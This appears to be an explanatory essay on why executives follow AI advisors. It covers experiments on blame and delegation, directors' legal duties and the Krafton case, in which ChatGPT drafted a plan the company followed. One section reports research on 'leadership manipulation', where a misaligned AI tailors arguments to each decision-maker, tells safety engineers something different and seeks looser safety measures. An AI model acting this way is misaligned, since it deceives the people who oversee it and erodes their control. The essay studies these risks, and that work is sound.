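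In the experiment that followed, managers had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing planted errors. Finance managers received budgets and human resources managers received job descriptions. The researchers told some managers that the documents had been drafted with an AI tool, others that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had drafted them, and the rest that a human employee called Alex had. The analysis covers 813 managers.

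The table shows, in percentage points, the effect of calling the author an AI employee instead of an AI tool. The accuracy score combines the share of errors a manager caught with the share of the manager's objections that were correct.

| | All managers | Firms without AI on their charts | Firms with AI on their charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score | −0.4 | +1.5 | −6.9 |
| Managers who asked for a further review | +2.6 | −3.1 | +22.1 |
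| Responsibility that managers assigned to themselves | −1.7 | +0.5 | −9.3 |
| Responsibility that managers assigned to the AI system | +3.2 | +1.7 | +8.4 |

For managers as a whole, the label had no statistically significant effects (first column). Effects appear only among managers whose firms already treat AI as staff. Their accuracy score fell from 44 to about 37, a drop of 16%, and the share who asked for a further review rose from 50% to 72%.

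Some accounts of the study leave out that the result applies only to the subgroup. The consultancy BCG's summary of Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026), in *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, reports that managers found 18% fewer errors when the researchers presented AI as an employee, as if this applied to all managers. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Heil, 2026), which describes a later version of the paper, reports a fall of 17% and limits it to the subgroup.

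These managers don't seem to have trusted the AI employee more, since more trust should have led them to ask for fewer further reviews. The label also had no clear effect on how much authority they thought a company should give to AI. Wiles told HCAMag, in *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, that managers weren't necessarily impressed by the work but felt that checking it was "already not my job". This diffusion of responsibility can also produce cover. According to Heil, the later version of the paper points out that asking for another review "creates a record that the manager did not sign off alone".

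The extra reviews could have a more innocent explanation, which is that managers honestly doubted work they had done carelessly. The researchers paid managers for requesting a further review if they had caught less than half the errors, and penalised them for requesting one if they had caught more, so a manager who knew they had checked badly was right to ask. (When a further review was free, 98% of the AI tool group asked for one.) But such doubt wouldn't explain why the managers were careless in the first place.

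The subgroup results are also uncertain. If the 23% share held among the managers who finished the experiment, the subgroup had about 190 people, or just over 60 for each description of the author. With groups of that size, the 22-point rise in requests has a margin of error of about 17 points either way. Heil adds that the researchers hadn't preregistered this split as their main comparison. The experiment's registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists five kinds of outcome, including confidence and attitudes to AI. With so many outcomes and ways to divide the sample, a few large differences can appear by chance.

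The researchers checked whether the subgroup stood out for some other reason. Firms that put AI on their charts tend to be large and to work in technology or finance, but dividing the managers by company size, industry or their own use of AI didn't produce the same pattern.

The descriptions also differed in more than the label. The finance managers read that they had "recently started using" the AI tool, but that ALEX-3 had been on their team for six months. Managers have reason to check a new tool more carefully than an assistant with a six-month record, so familiarity may explain some of the apparent effect of the job title.

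Managers in these firms treated the human employee's work differently from the AI employee's. If anything, they reviewed it slightly more accurately than the AI tool's and asked for fewer further reviews. They seem to have put the AI employee in a category of its own, something that could be at fault but that nobody could discipline. In an interview reported in Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, one manager described how colleagues discussed an AI agent named Kevin: "Kevin made a mistake. Why did Kevin make a mistake?"

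### When the boss will ask for an explanation

An AI system is useful as cover only if the people who assign blame accept it as an excuse. *Managerial advice-taking*, an earlier study by Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch in European Management Review, tested whether managers expect those people to accept it.

The researchers asked managers in Germany, Austria and Switzerland to play the head of a business that makes walking aids and to forecast the next year's sales. Each manager received a recommended forecast, which some believed came from a human marketing expert and others from an AI system. The researchers deliberately used a forecasting method that lagged behind growing sales, so a manager who cared only about accuracy should have changed the recommendation.

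If a manager's forecast missed by more than 10%, the imaginary company's board would question the manager's competence and demand a written explanation of at least 200 characters. But some managers wouldn't have to explain anything if they left the advisor's forecast alone, however wrong it was. The table shows how much managers changed the advisor's forecast on average.

| Advisor | Managers who couldn't blame the advisor | Managers who could |
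|---|---|---|
| Human marketing expert | 5.1% | 2.8% |
| AI system | 5.2% | 6.0% |

Managers with a human advisor made much smaller changes to the forecast when they could blame the advisor, but managers with an AI advisor did not. The rules let both groups blame the advisor in the same way, so if managers had only wanted to avoid writing a couple of sentences, they should have left the AI system's forecast alone too. Aschauer and colleagues had predicted the difference, arguing that managers can't be sure a superior will accept that a machine was to blame.

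The exception was managers who felt at ease dealing with AI. Aschauer and colleagues called this measure the AI system's "social competence", although the questions were mostly about the managers' own comfort. When managers could blame the AI system, the more comfortable half changed the system's forecast by 4.5% and the less comfortable half by 6.9%. The AI system in the scenario only forecast sales. The experiment didn't test one that can hold a conversation and defend its reasoning, which might make more managers comfortable and so more willing to use it as cover.

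The sample was small, because the researchers started with 225 managers and excluded 82 for failing questions about the instructions. Only 56 of the remaining 143 had an advisor they could blame, and 23 of those had a human one. Given these uneven numbers, more managers seem to have misunderstood the instructions for the blame conditions. If so, those who passed may not be comparable with the rest. The difference between human and AI advisors was also just short of statistical significance by the usual standard (p = 0.059).

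### When nobody will ask

Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, found the opposite preference in a setting without a boss. Participants chose between two real donations, one buying a mosquito net for one child and the other buying vitamin A supplements for seven. The researchers carried out the choice for one participant in ten. Before choosing, participants could hand the decision to an AI system or to another participant, depending on their group. Those who did so would never learn which donation was made.

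In the first experiment, with 800 people, mostly students in Karlsruhe, 17% handed the decision to AI and 6.75% to a person. In the second, with more than 4,800 members of the public in Germany and the United States, the figures were 27.8% and 18.3%.

In the second experiment, the researchers told half the participants that the choice was hypothetical, to test whether people were trying to avoid responsibility.

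| | Real donation | Hypothetical donation |
|---|---|---|
| Handed the decision to AI | 29.7% | 25.9% |
| Handed the decision to a person | 15.9% | 20.7% |
| Rated AI's ability to make such decisions, if AI was available (1 to 5) | 2.81 | 2.63 |
| Rated AI's ability to make such decisions, if only a person was available (1 to 5) | 2.47 | 2.47 |

People delegated more decisions to AI when something depended on the result, and they also rated its abilities more highly. Hüholt and Szech interpret this as self-serving belief. Someone who wants to avoid a hard decision has a reason to believe that AI will make it well, and few people know enough about AI to be sure that it won't. The ratings didn't change when people could delegate only to another person, because then they had nothing to gain from thinking highly of AI.

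This is the closest any of these experiments comes to Bénabou's theory of motivated belief, and it has the advantage of randomly assigning who faced a real decision. But the rise of 0.18 points is small, and even the higher rating is below the middle of the scale. Some participants may also have sincerely revised their opinion upwards, because facing a real choice that they could give to AI was a reason to think harder about what AI can do.

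The reasons participants gave for delegating to AI sound like trust. In the first experiment, 44% of those who delegated to AI said it would make a better decision, while 19% mentioned handing over responsibility. Among the much smaller number who delegated to a person, 4% expected a better decision and 44% wanted to hand over responsibility. People may find it easier to admit to themselves that they are shifting responsibility when they delegate to a person. When they delegate to AI, they can give the respectable reason that it will make a better decision, and they may believe it.

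But they knew nothing about the AI system's quality. The researchers had trained it on the choices of participants who decided for themselves, so anyone who delegated to it hoping for better judgment received an imitation of those choices.

### Taking the blame for an AI system's mistake

Piotr Gaczek and Grzegorz Leszczyński studied managers facing ethically questionable marketing decisions. The managers felt more responsible when AI was involved and didn't try to shift the blame onto it, according to *How artificial intelligence is reshaping accountability*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business.

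A second article from the university, *Me and the Other. Why we can't blame the algorithm?*, explains this using the example of a questionable proposal to use certain data. When the proposal came from the human resources department, a manager could assume that the specialists knew better and had a justification. When an algorithm made the same proposal, the manager had nobody to share the moral judgment with, because an algorithm, though it can be faulty, can't consider whether a proposal is right.

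If AI makes managers feel more responsible, it may also make them less willing to take advice. *Artificial Intelligence in Managerial Decisions*, a 2022 conference paper on marketing managers, found that those who felt highly responsible for a decision were less likely to accept recommendations in general. That would fit the behaviour of the managers forecasting sales of walking aids, who changed the AI system's forecast most when they could have blamed it.

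Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found a similar effect in four experiments with about 1,800 adults recruited online. Participants read about a bank employee who processed loan applications in a team with either a colleague or an AI system. An internal investigation found the team at fault, for example for discriminating against applicants, but nothing in the story showed which member had caused the problem. Participants divided the responsibility between the two members on a scale from 0 to 100.

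Participants assigned more responsibility to the human when the other team member was an AI system. Those who judged the team from outside assigned the human 9 to 14 points more than in a team of two people, and those who imagined being on the team took 7 to 10 points more themselves. The second result is more surprising, because you would expect people working with an untrustworthy machine to blame the machine.

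Nyilasy and colleagues think the reason is autonomy. People see an AI system as carrying out instructions within limits set by others, and see the human as the one who could have questioned the result. Differences in perceived autonomy accounted for a little under half of the effect in the experiment that measured them. This evidence is weaker because participants rated autonomy and responsibility one after the other on similar scales, and someone who chose the human end of the first scale might do the same on the second.

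In the first experiment, people who imagined an AI teammate took 48 points of responsibility on average, compared with 41 for those who imagined a human teammate, but their answers varied much more (a standard deviation of 33 points against 24). Most people with a human teammate split the blame fairly evenly, while more of those with an AI teammate gave extreme answers, so some probably took nearly all the blame and others hardly any.

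### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they made different comparisons. Nyilasy's team compared an AI system with a person, while Wiles mainly compared two descriptions of an AI system. Giving an AI tool a job title could make managers feel less responsible for its work than they would without the title, but still more responsible than they would feel for a colleague's work.

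The figures from Wiles and colleagues allow a rough comparison between AI and human employees. In firms without AI on their organization charts, managers assigned themselves about 7 points more responsibility for the AI employee's drafts than for the human employee's. This difference is close to the result for people who imagined having an AI teammate, but it could be due to chance. In firms with AI on their charts, managers assigned themselves about 15 points less responsibility for the AI employee's drafts than for the human's. People may therefore hold themselves responsible for what an AI system does at first, and stop when their employer begins to treat it as a colleague. However, the firms weren't chosen at random, and nobody has followed managers through such a change.

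The experiments also measured different kinds of responsibility:

- **Felt responsibility** is what people think they deserve. The donors who delegated to AI reported less of it, though people who felt less responsible to begin with may have been more likely to delegate.
- **Assigned responsibility** is what other people think they deserve. The outside observers of the bank team put more of it on the human.
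- **Enforceable responsibility** is what a board, court or regulator can act on. It stays with people, whatever the AI system's job title.

An executive who follows an AI system's advice might feel less responsible for the decision but be held more responsible by everyone else. The sales managers seem to have anticipated this. They used a human advisor, but not an AI system, to protect themselves from the board, while the donors, who had no board to answer to, preferred to delegate to AI. Similarly, in Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment, passing a decision to a die gave less protection than passing it to a person.

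Timing may also matter. The donors could hand over a decision before anything had gone wrong and never learned the outcome, whereas the participants in the loan experiments already knew that the team had done harm. It is easier to believe that an AI system will take care of a decision than to believe, after a scandal, that the system had caused the harm.

The human's role in the decision also differed. The donors handed the decision over completely, while the marketing managers had to agree to the algorithm's proposal, which is a choice a person can be blamed for. An executive who takes advice is usually in the managers' position, because the executive still signs off on the decision.

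### How close the participants were to senior executives

The managers in Wiles's experiment were fairly senior. About half were directors or vice presidents, and the others included chief financial officers. But they were checking documents for an imaginary company, so careless work couldn't harm their careers. The sales managers all had budgets and staff, but more than half supervised fewer than ten people. They could earn at most €1.92, and the worst penalty was having to write a short explanation to a fictional board.

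The people in the other blame experiments were less like bank executives. The donors were students and members of the public, and the participants in the loan experiments only imagined working at a bank. The people who forecast Nvidia's share price were executives, but forecasting one share price is a much smaller matter than approving a bank's exposure to mortgages.

Higher stakes could change the results in either direction. When the donation was real, people delegated more to AI and less to other people, which suggests that pressure makes AI more attractive as a way to avoid a decision. But a donor's mistake would have cost a charity only a few dollars, and no one would have asked the donor to account for it. A bank's chief executive answers to directors, regulators and shareholders. If they judge as the observers in the loan experiments did, they will put more of the blame on the executive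 for a mistake made with an AI system than for one made with a colleague.

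## Which motive leaves an executive more exposed to a persuasive AI advisor

A persuasive AI advisor can change what an executive believes about a project, or what the executive expects to suffer if it fails. Only changing the belief requires a convincing argument. An executive who wants cover may follow advice they privately think is poor.

Lloyds Banking Group announced an AI system for its boardroom in April 2026, according to *Corporate responsibility and directors' duties in the era of Artificial Intelligence* (Bell, 2026), a lecture by the Chief Justice of New South Wales. Lloyds' executives reportedly use it mostly to prepare for meetings. A system that summarises board papers affects which facts an executive sees, even if it isn't used to argue for a takeover.

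### What it takes to lead each kind of executive

An executive who trusts the advisor will follow it on any subject where it seems competent. If it forecasts loan losses well for two years, the executive may also trust its advice on an acquisition, which is a very different problem. But this trust depends on results, so a few visible mistakes should weaken it. Bell notes that chatbots answer with great confidence but readily withdraw or change their answers when challenged, so an executive who argues back may discover this weakness quickly.

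Tail risk is the exception, because the mistakes rarely show. An advisor that recommended the insurance trade described earlier, which loses money on average, would have a 94.5% chance of looking right for seven years.

An AI advisor doesn't have to persuade an executive who wants cover. The executive can keep following it after losing faith in it, as long as directors, regulators and shareholders still accept its advice as a good reason for a decision. Its influence depends on their trust, so if they trust its advice on credit risk but not on hiring, it won't affect the executive's hiring decisions. A scandal at another bank could also suddenly end its influence, even if it had never given this executive bad advice.

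An executive who wants a bonus already knows which project to approve and is looking for permission. Such an executive is easy to encourage but hard to restrain, and may respond to advice against the project by rephrasing the question or trying another system until the answer is yes.

Executives with self-serving beliefs also prefer to be told yes, but they need to believe the answer. They are open to advice that flatters them, even subtly. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), people seeking advice favoured an AI advisor that gave reasons based on their values but recommended a decision that didn't follow from those values. If executives are similar, an advisor could lead a chief executive who prides himself on prudence into a risky deal by calling it prudent. The preference weakened when the researchers asked about giving the advisor more autonomy, and more people then wanted no AI system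 at all. So people may be easier to sway when they feel the decision is still theirs.

### A worked example

Suppose an executive must approve or reject a project. The table gives the personal consequences in points, which combine money, reputation and the risk of losing the job. Rejecting the project scores zero. The numbers are invented.

| How the executive approved the project | If it succeeds | If it fails |
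|---|---|---|
| Alone, without advice | +10 | −40 |
| On the advisor's recommendation | +10 | −10 |
| Against the advisor's objection | +10 | −100 |

A cover-seeker thinks a project has a 60% chance of success. Approving it without the advisor's recommendation would score 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 40 = −10 on average, so the executive rejects it. If the advisor recommends it, the executive still thinks the chance of success is 60%, but approving it would now score 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = +2 on average, so the executive approves it.

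Now take an executive who would lose 40 points for a failure whatever the advisor had said. This executive approves only projects with more than an 80% chance of success, so the advisor has to change his or her mind. Let a be how often the executive thinks the advisor is right, about good and bad projects alike. After a recommendation, the executive's estimate rises from 60% to

0.6a / (0.6a + 0.4(1 − a))

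This passes 80% only if a is above about 73%.

The advisor can also stop good projects. A cover-seeker who sees an 85% chance of success would approve the project without an advisor, because the average payoff is +2.5. If the advisor objects, the average falls to −6.5 and the executive drops the project, again without changing their estimate of its chances.

For each executive, the advisor's opinion determines the decision on a range of projects. The next table shows where that range begins and ends, measured by the executive's estimate before hearing the advice. The believers always lose 40 points for a failure.

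| Executive | Approves a recommended project if the estimate is above | Approves a project the advisor opposes if the estimate is above |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the advisor | 80% | 80% |
| Cover-seeker who learns nothing from the advisor | 50% | 91% |
| Believer who thinks it is right 60% of the time | 73% | 86% |
| Believer who thinks it is right 80% of the time | 50% | 94% |
| Believer who thinks it is right 90% of the time | 31% | 97% |

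With these penalties, an executive who wants cover is about as easy to lead as one who believes the advisor is right 80% of the time. A believer who trusts the advisor more than that is more exposed than the cover-seeker. But if a run of mistakes cuts the believer's confidence from 90% to 60%, the advisor's opinion will matter only for projects between 73% and 86%. The cover-seeker's range stays at 50% to 91% until outsiders lose confidence too.

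The effects of trust and cover also add together. An executive who has cover and thinks the advisor is right 80% of the time will approve any recommended project with an estimated chance of success above 20%.

All of this depends on the penalties. If an executive who followed the advisor and failed lost 40 points, the same as one who had acted alone, a recommendation would give no cover. For a director, the law partly determines the size of that penalty.

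### Whether directors may rely on AI as they rely on experts

As of 2026, the law gives directors little protection for relying directly on an AI system. The Delaware Code calls the outside expert directors may rely on an "other person". A lawyers' note on Mondaq argues that an AI system isn't such a person, so directors must rely on the people who use the system and check its output. California's statute also lists the kinds of people directors may rely on, as JD Supra points out.

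The law firm Goodwin's guide *Governing the Board's Own Use of AI* (2026) gives a reason to treat AI output differently from a human expert's advice. A board can question a human expert, who has professional duties and a career to lose. An AI system has no such duties or career, so Goodwin advises directors to test its output and weigh it as one input among several, not as "advice entitled to deference".

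A director might reply that the AI system's supplier is the expert. Delaware requires directors to be "natural persons" but has no such requirement for experts, so a firm could qualify. The director would still have to reasonably believe that the question was within the supplier's expertise, which would be hard to argue if a general-purpose chatbot had advised on a merger.

These are lawyers' readings of statutes, and the courts have said little. *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reports that no Delaware court had ruled by mid-May on a claim that a board had failed to oversee AI risks.

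Bell writes that directors in Australia can delegate their powers to a person but not to an AI system. The law presumes that relying on an expert's advice was reasonable only if the expert was a person and the director assessed the advice independently. Bell asks how a director could independently assess an AI system's answer when nobody can see the data or reasoning behind it. He thinks it "extremely doubtful" that a director who simply adopted such a recommendation could use the business judgment defence, because the director must have made a judgment and had reasons for it.

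He was giving a lecture and stressed that he was raising questions that might come before him in court. The first Australian judgment to discuss directors' use of AI, *ASIC v Bekier*, came earlier in 2026. It concerned the casino company Star Entertainment, whose directors had complained about the length of their board papers. The judge, Michael Lee, accepted that AI was changing how directors read such material but said boards should control its use openly. Clayton Utz's *The role of AI in corporate governance* stresses that directors still owe the duty of care personally and can't delegate it.

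British law requires directors to exercise independent judgment. Langenbucher (2024) similarly argues in *AI Judgment Rule(s)* that board members in Europe and elsewhere may seek expert help but must take responsibility for their decisions. Montagnani and Passador (2026) argue in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act* that courts defer to directors because the directors made the decision themselves. Directors who follow an AI system uncritically weaken that reason and might lose the courts' deference. The EU's AI Act doesn't regulate boards directly, so this argument concerns how judges may come to think.

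Directors may, however, face legal pressure to use AI. Bell quotes the law professor Patrick O'Malley, who suggests that directors will have to take in far more information than before to count as well informed, and that this may mean using AI. Montagnani and Passador add that once AI is standard for analysing risk, failing to adopt it could itself become a breach of duty. If so, directors would take a greater risk by ignoring an AI system's warning, which is the situation in the last row of the first table.

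The law therefore does little to protect a director who simply followed an AI system's advice, but the director can ask the chief risk officer to review the recommendation and present it to the board. The director is then relying on an officer, as the statute allows. A proper review gives the bank a safeguard, but even if the officer doesn't check the work properly, presenting it to the board gives the director nearly as much cover as any other report. Bell thinks the director may also need reason to believe that the expert uses AI competently.

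AI advice also leaves a record. Goodwin warns that the other side in a lawsuit may be able to obtain a director's questions to a chatbot. A director who had to ask five times before getting a yes would be safer if that record didn't exist.

### A chief executive who asked ChatGPT

In a Delaware case, an executive took a chatbot's advice on a large decision. The South Korean games company Krafton bought the studio Unknown Worlds in 2021 for $500 million and promised up to $250 million more if the studio earned enough. In May 2025, Krafton's staff forecast an extra payment of $191.8 million in their base case and valued the whole studio at about $93.5 million. The chief executive, Changhan Kim, feared that paying would make him look like a "pushover".

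Krafton's head of corporate development, Maria Park, warned Kim that firing the studio's leaders would probably not cancel the payment and could lead to a lawsuit. Kim then consulted ChatGPT, which also responded that the payment would be difficult to cancel. But it then suggested a task force, and later wrote a plan for what to do if the studio refused a deal. The plan included winning over the fans, taking control of the publishing rights and preparing a legal defence. Krafton followed most of it over the next month and fired the studio's three leaders.

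In *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (Will, 2026), the judge ruled in March that Krafton had broken the contract. She reinstated the studio's chief executive, extended the period for earning the extra payment, and left any damages to be decided later. The case was about a contract, so she didn't have to decide whether a director may rely on AI.

Kim seems closest to the executive who wants permission, because he appears to have known what he wanted and used ChatGPT to work out how to get it. He didn't defer to it as a believer might, since he carried on even though its first answer agreed with Park's. He also doesn't look like someone who wanted cover. He admitted deleting some of the relevant conversations, which a cover-seeker would want to keep, although he may have seen their value differently once the dispute began. Fear of blame may still have given him the goal, because he had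 led the purchase and said he would have to answer for it.

Park and ChatGPT both warned Kim, but ChatGPT then gave him a plan for getting what he wanted. Although the case doesn't show that ChatGPT persuaded him of anything, it shows that an advisor can do harm by planning how to carry out an aim the executive already has.

### Arguments that AI could steer leaders

ChatGPT had no evident aim of its own in the Krafton case, but some researchers worry about systems that do. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) lists "leadership manipulation" among the behaviours that developers should test for. A system engaged in this would identify decision-makers and adapt its arguments to each one's role to win looser safety measures or more freedom for itself. One warning sign is that it tells different people different things. For example, it might disparage a safety objection to an executive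 but seem fully compliant to the safety engineers.

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) makes a similar argument about systems that AI companies use internally. Employees still make the final decisions there, so a system with harmful goals would have a reason to influence them. The paper argues that such attempts would probably succeed within a few years, because AI systems are improving and companies' defences are inadequate.

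An advisor could also steer a bank without any plan of its own. Montagnani and Passador note that a supplier may design a system around goals that differ from its customer's. They compare this to a Delaware case in which the court criticised the directors of Del Monte Foods for relying on financial advisers who had a conflict of interest and failing to question them properly. For instance, a bank might buy an advisor from a firm that also sells trading software and find that it often recommends more trading.

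These arguments concern what could happen and don't establish which executives would give in first. But a system that adapted its case to each person could exploit all four motives. It could cite its record to a believer, offer a cover-seeker a well-documented file, find an exception in the rules for a bonus-seeker, and tell an executive with a self-serving belief that the critics lacked vision. Giving people different information would be especially effective against a cover-seeker, who relies on other people's approval and has little reason to ask what the advisor told those people.

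### What experiments have tested

None of the experiments on managers directly compares the motives, though they come close. Aschauer's team varied whether managers could blame an advisor for a bad sales forecast, but the advisor only supplied a number and didn't argue for it. In the Nvidia experiment, executives talked to a chatbot, but the researchers didn't vary who would take the blame.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Managerial Decisions*, marketing managers who felt highly responsible for a decision resisted advice only when it came from an algorithm. A second experiment linked this resistance to their sense of owning the decision. This suggests that responsibility offers some protection against AI advice. But a manager can feel responsible because of conscience or fear of the board, and these motives would lead to different behaviour if the board began to trust the algorithm.

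In a direct test, researchers would give executives the same project and have an AI system argue for it. They would randomly decide whether following the system's advice reduced the penalty for failure, and ask each executive to estimate the project's chance of success before and after the conversation. Executives who approved the project after raising their estimates would have been persuaded, while those who approved it without changing their estimates would have been looking for cover.

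### Matching the remedy to the motive

**Testing the advisor** should help most with believers. If tests show it is right only 60% of the time, its recommendation will raise a believer's estimate for the 60% project to 69%, which isn't enough for approval. The tests should include rare disasters, since an ordinary track record will contain few or none. A bank could also ask the system the same question twice, once as an eager chief executive and once as a worried risk officer, and compare the answers. A cover-seeker will ignore bad results unless the board and the regulator see them too.

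Personal liability changes how cover-seekers decide. In the example, an executive who fails on a recommended project loses 10 points. Raising that loss above 15 would stop the cover-seeker from approving the 60% project. The cover-seeker would still reject the good project that the advisor opposed, unless the penalty for failing after overruling the advisor fell from 100 to below about 57. The executive should face much the same penalty whether or not they followed the advice. Setting both penalties at 100 would remove the cover, but the executive would then reject any project with less than a 91% chance of success.

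Liability would have less effect on a sincere believer. If the cost of failure rose from 40 to 60, the believer would have to think the advisor was right 80% of the time, up from 73%, to approve the 60% project. An executive who thinks it is right 90% of the time would approve the project at either cost.

Courts can impose serious penalties on executives. Neilson reports in *Star's senior lawyer fails to explain away misconduct, court finds* that Star Entertainment's former chief executive was fined A$700,000 and banned from managing companies for six years, though not for using AI. It is harder to decide what an executive must prove. Hinks (2026) reports in *Directors 'should be liable' for AI boardroom use* that two Italian professors propose holding directors liable if they can't show that they understood and documented AI's role in a decision. As under Britain's Senior Managers Regime,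 orderly records would be weak proof of understanding, especially when an AI system can write them.

**Deferred pay** is aimed at the bonus-seeker. Suppose the bank pays the 10 points as soon as the executive approves a project, and never takes them back. If a project the advisor recommended fails, the executive loses 10 points, which only cancels the bonus. The executive can't end up worse off, and so will approve any recommended project, however bad. If the bank pays only when a project succeeds, the executive will reject recommended projects with less than a 50% chance of success. Deferral is a big improvement, but it leaves the cover in place and does little about losses so rare that they usually arrive after the bank has paid out.

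Independent dissent is the best remedy for self-serving belief, because executives with this motive won't look for bad news. The dissenter needs different information and a different AI system from the executive's, since two people who consult the same system may repeat the same mistake. Dissent can also help an executive who wants cover, because a written objection from a respected colleague makes it safer to overrule the advisor now and harder to blame it later. Montagnani and Passador want boards to record when they disagree with an AI system's recommendation, and these records would also show whether boards ever disagree.

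Appointing an AI expert to the board is a riskier way to get dissent. The D&O Diary's *AI and Corporate Governance* (2026) describes a memo warning that the other directors might defer to the expert and stop learning about AI themselves. The expert may also have investments in AI companies or ties to suppliers. The bank would then be trusting one person who vouches for the system instead of trusting the system itself, much as Citigroup's chief executive relied on his chief risk officer.

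A dissenter also needs some power. Park warned Kim in writing that his idea could end in a lawsuit, but Krafton fired the studio's leaders a month later. If dismissing them had required the consent of a second person who shared Park's doubts, Kim could not have acted on a chatbot's advice without first persuading that person.
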